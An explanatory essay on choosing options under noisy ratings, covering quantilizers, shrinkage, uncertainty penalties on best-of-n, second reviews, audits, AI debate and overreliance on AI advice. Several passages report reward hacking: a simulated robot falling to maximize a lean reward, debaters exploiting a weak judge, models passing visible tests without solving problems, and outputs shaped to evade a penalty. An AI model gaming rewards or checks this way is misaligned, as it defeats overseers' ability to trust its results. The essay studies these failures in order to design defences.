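*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) argues that randomly rejecting some papers before review could improve the papers a journal publishes, because reviewers with fewer papers make smaller errors. Whether this works depends on how quickly errors shrink. In the main examples, removing 10% of papers reduces the noise in reviews by 57%, which seems far too optimistic. Huang found no robust rise in disagreement at ICLR while submissions grew about 24-fold, though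 the conference must also have recruited many more reviewers.

### Picking at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar rule for AI systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a *quantilizer*, which starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a person would be likely to take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how good they seem and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

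This limits the harm from options that the approver badly overrates. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks any given action at most ten times as often as the trusted distribution produces it. If one in a million actions from the trusted distribution is disastrous, the quantilizer picks a disastrous one at most once in 100,000 times, even if the approver gives every disastrous action top marks. In general, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple.

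Best-of-10 has the same limit on harm, because a disastrous action can be chosen only if it is among the ten. But a quantilizer gets more true value for the same risk. In the officer's case, with a reliability of 0.5, a random pick from the top 10% has an expected true value of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for the best of ten. Taylor proved that no rule with that limit can do better than a quantilizer.

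The table compares these random picks with the best of 1,000. The last column uses the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example. Those errors are also larger overall, so the useful comparison is within each column.

| How the officer chooses | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.88 | 0.64 |
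| At random from the top 10% | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| At random from all | 0 | 0 |

With normal errors, picking at random from the top 10% gives up almost half of the value available to the officer. With heavy-tailed errors, it gives more than twice as much as taking the top-rated proposal. An officer who knew the errors had this heavy-tailed distribution could do slightly better without a lottery, by funding a proposal rated about 3, which has an expected true value of 1.0. So the random pick is mainly useful to someone who suspects that the very highest ratings are misleading but doesn't know the rating at which they become so.

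A quantilizer also helps when a search would otherwise select for the approver's errors. A persuasive but harmful plan that people almost never come up with will stay rare, however highly the approver would rate it. But this works only if the distribution is trustworthy, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a distribution would come from. A pool of applicants who have learned what pleases is not trustworthy. Among the ski resort's applicants, extreme distorters made up 56% of the top 10% by conscientiousness score, so a lottery among that group would still have picked one more than half the time.

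The guarantee has other conditions too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates it in terms of the gap between the measured reward and true performance. If the approver never underrates an action, and overrates ordinary actions by k on average, then

expected true value of the pick ≥ its expected rating − k/q.

The guarantee fails if the approver can also underrate actions by any amount. Enormous underratings could then cancel out equally large overratings, leaving a small average error even though the quantilizer could select mainly the overrated actions.

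Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, with human play as the trusted distribution. One game rewarded a simulated robot for how far it leaned forward, though its real task was to move forward without falling. A system trained to maximize this reward leaned over and fell. In all three games, quantilizers did better at the real task than systems trained to maximize the reward. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 in the robot game, did much better than imitating people. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

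The limit also weakens over long tasks. If a system picks each of 20 actions from the top 10%, a harmful sequence can become up to 10^20 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour, which makes the limit meaningless. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The system can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole plans, but then the approver has to judge whole plans.

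*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expresses doubt that optimizing less hard is worthwhile, because it makes a system worse at everything it does. The paper is more positive about limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning, as MONA does. The figures for normal errors show how large the loss in performance from optimizing less hard can be, but the loss is much smaller where the highest ratings are mostly mistakes.

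### Shrinking ratings towards the average

The officer can also allow for the winner's curse by correcting the ratings before using them. In the normal model, this means multiplying each rating, measured from the average, by the reliability. The officer will no longer be disappointed on average, but will still fund the same proposal, because multiplying every rating by the same number doesn't change their order.

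The choice changes when some ratings are noisier than others. In titotal's simulation with speculative charities, reliability was 0.8 for ordinary charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. A speculative charity's rating of 300 lives above average shrinks to 60, while an ordinary charity's rating of 150 above average shrinks to 120, so the ordinary charity becomes the better choice.

Heavy-tailed errors are similar, because an extreme rating is a sign of a large error. An officer who knows the errors have heavy tails will therefore prefer a proposal rated 3 to one rated 10.

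The Swiss model combines shrinkage with an adjustment for harsh reviewers. Heyard and colleagues tested it by simulating ten reviewers scoring 50 proposals, with some scores missing and one reviewer much noisier than the rest. The average squared error in a proposal's rank fell from 4.3 with simple averages to 3.7 with their basic model and 3.5 with the most elaborate version. The typical error was about two places with each of these methods, so simple averages are hard to improve on when most reviewers read most proposals.

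Shrinkage also requires knowing how noisy the ratings are. Shared errors make ratings look more reliable than they are, so the officer will shrink them too little. Shrinking them harder won't help if it affects overrated proposals and good ones equally.

### Marking down what the scorer is unsure about

A more cautious rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and chooses the option with the highest

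rating − λ × uncertainty,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. This differs from shrinkage for options with low ratings. Shrinkage raises an uncertain option that is rated below average, while the penalty lowers it further. The rule gives up some average value in exchange for protection against options that might be much worse than they look.

*From Curiosity to Caution* applies this to best-of-n. Uncertainty is hard to measure because a reward model gives a confident-looking number for any answer. The researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's ordinary answers. It predicts well for answers similar to those and badly for unusual ones, so they use its prediction error as the measure of uncertainty.

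They tested this on a small Llama model that wrote up to 512 answers per question. The second network had trained only on answers to school maths questions. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
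| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on school maths and raised the peak. It prevented about half of the decline on the varied reasoning questions, where the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost always wrong.

The most surprising results are in the last column, where the method ignores the reward model's score and picks the answer that the second network rates as most ordinary. On the two less familiar sets of questions, this beat both of the other methods. So the reward model's scores made the selection worse there, and adding a penalty only partly corrected the problem. A developer who saw this result might do better to replace the reward model than to adjust the penalty.

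What the second network predicts also matters. When it learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy on school maths when choosing among 512 answers never rose above 74.9%. The researchers proved that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting where true value is a linear function of the answer's features, under assumptions they call somewhat strong.

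The penalty lowers the scores of unusual answers, which suits questions where most unusual answers are wrong, but it would also lower the score of a correct but unfamiliar proof. The language model in these tests was fixed, so it could not learn which answers the second network rates as typical. If it were trained to raise the penalized score, it could learn to write wrong answers that look typical, and the penalty would miss them.

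## Second reviews, spot checks and independent answers

Lotteries, shrinkage and penalties reuse ratings the officer already has. The officer can also collect information that was not used to choose the winner, by asking someone new to rate the winner or by checking it against the facts.

### What a second rating adds

In the normal model, the best-rated of 100 proposals has an average rating of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. If the officer gives it to a fresh reviewer whose errors are independent and average zero, the new rating will average 1.77 too. The officer can therefore measure the winner's curse by the drop between the two ratings, without knowing any proposal's true value.

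A single second rating is weak evidence, because the drop from the first rating to the second varies between rounds with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The average drop over 20 rounds would typically be within 0.3 of the true mean. Heavy-tailed errors are easier to spot. In the earlier example, a proposal rated 10 has an expected true value of 0.41, so a fresh reviewer would usually give it an unremarkable score.

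A second rating can also improve the choice. Suppose the officer rates all 100 proposals once, then gets one fresh rating for each of the top ten. The last column of the table assumes that half of the variance in each reviewer's errors comes from mistakes the reviewers share.

| Design | Ratings needed | Winner's true value, independent errors | Winner's true value, half of error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
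| One rating each | 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Fresh ratings for the top ten, choose on the fresh rating alone | 110 | 1.95 | 1.83 |
| Fresh ratings for the top ten, choose on the sum of both | 110 | 2.03 | 1.89 |
| Two ratings each | 200 | 2.05 | 1.90 |

Ten extra ratings, one for each of the top ten proposals, work nearly as well as a hundred, because a proposal outside the top ten seldom turns out to be the best choice. But once the officer uses the fresh ratings to choose, the winner's fresh rating is no longer an unbiased estimate of its value. If the officer picks on the fresh rating alone, it averages about 3.2 for the winner, well above the true value of 1.95. An unbiased estimate would need a third reviewer.

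Errors that both reviewers share reduce the gain from a second review and make the winner's curse harder to detect. When half of the error is shared, the second reviewer rates the original winner at 2.66 on average, down from the first reviewer's 3.55. That drop is only half of the overrating. If all of the error were shared, the second reviewer would always give the same rating as the first.

The difference is larger when good options are rare. In the yes/no example, one option in 1,000 is good and 95% of approvals are mistakes. A second approver with the same error rates and independent errors would cut that to 29%. If the second approver accepted half of the bad options that the first had approved, 91% of approvals would still be mistakes.

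### Keeping reviewers out of training

These calculations assume that nobody has searched for options the second reviewer likes. This assumption fails if developers use the reviewer's verdicts as a training reward, because the model can then learn what both reviewers overrate, as happened with Zhou's panel of AI judges.

Information can leak without any training on the verdicts. Suppose a company tests each new version of a model on a fresh reviewer, discards the versions that fail and releases the first that passes. If every version has a serious fault and each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing it, there is a 64% chance that one of the first 20 versions will pass. The company may also tell its engineers why a version failed, and they will then work on whatever the reviewer noticed.

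A developer can guard against this by keeping some reviewers' ratings out of training and out of everyday decisions between versions. The developer should also record how often it consults these reviewers and replace them after they have influenced many choices. The drawback is that ratings kept for the final test can't help improve the model.

A reviewer who played no part in the selection can still make the same mistakes as the approver, as the fresh judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment showed. This is less likely if the reviewer uses different evidence, for example by rerunning an experiment instead of reading about it.

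### Checking some of the work properly

Thorough checks take too much work to use on everything. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a conference that verifies a share q of the work it receives and judges the rest by appearance. The conference's capacity to verify papers determines q. A conference that can verify 2,000 of the 10,000 papers it receives has a q of 0.2, which falls to 0.1 if submissions double and capacity stays the same.

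They write a paper's score as V + (1 − q)X, where V is its true value and X is the error in judging by appearance. If the two are independent, the correlation between score and true value is

(1 + (1 − q)² × r)^(−1/2),

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value.

This formula applies when the committee verifies part of every paper, which reduces the error in each score. If the committee instead verifies some papers completely and others not at all, (1 − q)² becomes 1 − q and the benefit is smaller. The table uses r = 1, as in the officer's case.

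| Share verified | Correlation, part of every paper | Correlation, whole papers at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.82 |

In the normal model, the square of this correlation is the reliability of the scores. If part of every paper is verified, the top paper therefore keeps 61% of its apparent lead over the average when q is 0.2 and 80% when q is 0.5.

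If the committee fully checks half of the papers, the scores of the other half will be more spread out because they still contain error. About 93% of the papers that score above 3 will therefore be unchecked. The committee could avoid favoring unchecked papers by shrinking their scores, or by using its checks on the papers it is about to accept.

### Will authors put their effort into substance?

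Verification also affects what authors work on. In the model, an author divides a fixed amount of effort between substance and appearance. Let f(e) be what the author gains from putting a share e into substance, with diminishing returns, and let γ be the gain from putting all of it into appearance when nobody checks. The author puts nothing into substance if

(1 − q) × γ ≥ f′(0),

where f′(0) is the gain per unit from the first bit of effort on substance.

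The applicant with ten hours earns one point for each hour on the research plan and two for each hour on presentation. If the funder verifies a fraction q of applications and removes the presentation points from those, an hour on presentation earns 2(1 − q) points on average. Working on the plan therefore earns more only if the funder verifies more than half of applications. If AI tools made an hour of presentation worth ten points, the funder would have to verify more than 90% to make the plan the better choice.

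The condition doesn't depend on r. Authors may therefore stop putting effort into quality as soon as making a paper look good becomes easy enough, even at a conference whose scores have tracked quality well in the past, and nobody could predict the change from those scores.

The argument depends on applicants not knowing which applications the funder will check. Suppose the funder checks 60% of them. If no one can predict which ones, all applicants work on the plan. But if applicants can predict this, the 40% who expect no check put all ten hours into presentation and score 20 points, while the honest applicants score 10. The worthless proposals then fill the top of the ranking, even though the funder still checks 60% of applications.

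You et al. acknowledge that real committees choose what to examine strategically, not at random. Authors can often guess what a committee will check, such as whether the code runs, and neglect what it won't, such as whether the comparison was fair. They can also appear to satisfy a checklist without actually doing so. You et al. cite a 2024 trial at NeurIPS in which an AI assistant got authors to follow the conference's checklist more closely, but authors could fool it by inventing justifications.

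To make checks less predictable, You and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of accepted papers. They argue that even rare audits can deter authors from publishing results that won't survive scrutiny. That works only if authors who fail an audit lose enough. If the funder in the example audits 10% of applications, an applicant who spends every hour on presentation still scores 20 nine times in ten, so failing an audit must take away at least 80 points to make honesty the better strategy. Yet You and colleagues favour publishing audit results as corrections rather than punishments. A public correction hurts an author's reputation, but perhaps not enough to deter them.

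### What an audit found in court

Audits can also measure how many bad options an approver lets through. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 debt-collection cases in Los Angeles where the court had granted a default judgment, which a creditor can win when the defendant doesn't respond. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely.

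In a random sample of 92 requests, the auditors found six with such defects, and the court had approved all six. Its staff spend about four minutes on a case with roughly 55 pages of documents. The auditors took 14 minutes on average, and three of them examined each case.

The researchers then built an AI assistant that says whether a case meets each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the file. In a randomized experiment with 66 law students, students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and spent 26% less time on it.

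| Kind of defect | Defective cases | Defects missed, alone and with AI | Valid cases rejected, alone and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 11 | 27%, 18% | 18%, 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 39%, 6% | 7%, 9% |
| Creditor could correct it | 44 | 14%, 11% | 31%, 18% |

For the most serious defects, the improvement came almost entirely from students rejecting fewer valid cases. Accuracy rose from 81% to 90%, or about 18 more correct decisions out of 204. About 17 of those were valid cases that students would otherwise have rejected, and only one was a bad case that they would have approved. The assistant clearly reduced false approvals only in cases where the creditor had asked for too much money.

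Even there, some of the effect may come from the time limit. After ten minutes, the website automatically marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. Assisted students were faster, so they probably had fewer requirements approved this way. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students had avoided.

### Critiques and debates

An AI critic can look for faults instead of recommending a verdict. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. An author who knew this could leave out an awkward result instead of misreporting it.

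Litvak didn't count false alarms, which take reviewers time to dismiss. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture papers, AI reviews raised most of the concerns that human reviewers had, especially the severe ones, along with many non-issues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

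In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. If one debater makes a misleading argument, the other has a reason to expose it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asking 507 people about ten little-known technologies. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate of up to 600 words between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the technology.

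Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Participants had to pick one of the statements, so the share endorsing the false one fell from 58.7% to 42.4%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the truth half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead of the adviser group, but each group had only about 80 or 90 people, so that gap could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes after the debate, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

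An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reported 70.1% accuracy for people who judged COVID-19 claims after a debate. Neither set of debaters had trained against its human judges. According to Carro and colleagues, other researchers have trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. This improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

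*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results under a more realistic condition, in which participants knew that the AI was usually right. In one study, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, recording their own guess before consulting an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no clear benefit. But an exploratory comparison, the one that matters most for false approvals, found that they were significantly more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong.

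In another study, 106 freelancers saw the AI's answer to each of 48 questions and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also got an AI-written list of things to look up. Those with the list were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for those without it, nor were they more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help.

Research made both groups more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. People may have confirmed some true detail in the answer and become more confident in its conclusion. They spent about 16 hours each on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Ten people who did their research without seeing the AI's answers also scored 73%.

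### Answering before seeing the proposal

A reviewer who sees a confident answer may never form an independent one. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

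Committing to an answer first worked well for Zhou's AI judge, but the results for people are more mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments in which committing to a judgment first reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three methods meant to make people think harder reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

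In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues had doctors record their own diagnoses of difficult kidney cases before seeing GPT-5's suggestions. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 25.4% of cases before they saw the suggestions and 57.5% afterward. In a separate group of doctors without AI, the figure was 37.2%.

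Wrong advice turned only one of 69 initially correct answers into an incorrect one. But the 69 seem to include answers followed by correct advice, so the risk for a doctor who sees wrong advice must be higher than one in 69. The trial also had no group that saw the AI's suggestion first, so it can't show how much answering first protected the doctors.

Doctors also corrected only 85 of the 178 initial diagnoses that they had got wrong and the AI had got right. A stricter rule, accepting the AI's diagnosis only if the doctor had already thought of it, would have prevented all 85 corrections. People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can become attached to their own mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, after accounting for whether each answer was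 right.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomized trial with 70 doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. Doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The paper didn't report how often each group accepted wrong suggestions, so answering first could have reduced false approvals without raising the average score.

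In the trial, doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI, which was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of these cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen the doctor's answer. Two opinions are worth more than one only if neither is copied from the other, so the reviewer's answer should stay hidden from the AI until both have finished.

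Doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered before seeing the AI's output and 631 when they saw it first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%. That is little extra time for a doctor, who has to think through the case anyway. A grant reviewer can't write a rival research plan for every proposal, but could write down what a good plan must include before reading one. A persuasive proposal could still mislead the reviewer about whether it meets those requirements.

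Reviewers may also dislike the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that stricter versions of such methods have improved people's decisions but made the tools less pleasant to use.

### When checking is much cheaper than judging

Help works best when it gives people something they can check quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. The court assistant fits this pattern, because finding the date of a debtor's last payment can mean searching dozens of pages, while confirming it from a highlighted quotation takes seconds. By contrast, people given lists of research questions in the Recchia study still had to do the research.

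People also defer more as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Unfortunately, the hardest options to check are also those on which a search can most easily exploit the approver.

Software tests can make checking take very little effort, because a computer can run thousands of them on every program a model writes. A persuasive explanation also can't make a failing test pass. Opinions about code are less dependable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one AI reviewer accepted 28 faulty patches, including 16 whose faults it had described in its reviews. Tests that exposed those faults would have rejected the patches automatically. But tests catch only the faults they cover, and a model that can read or edit them may pass them without solving the problem, so developers need to keep some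 of them hidden.

Mathematicians may need months to check an ordinary proof, but a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so an author who tries a million approaches still can't get an invalid proof accepted, even one too long for anyone to read. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but this is usually much quicker than checking the proof themselves.

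In the conference model, this corresponds to a q of 1 for correctness. But correctness is only part of what makes a theorem or a program valuable. If a system produces a million valid theorems, someone still has to decide which ones are worth reading, because a proof checker only checks correctness.
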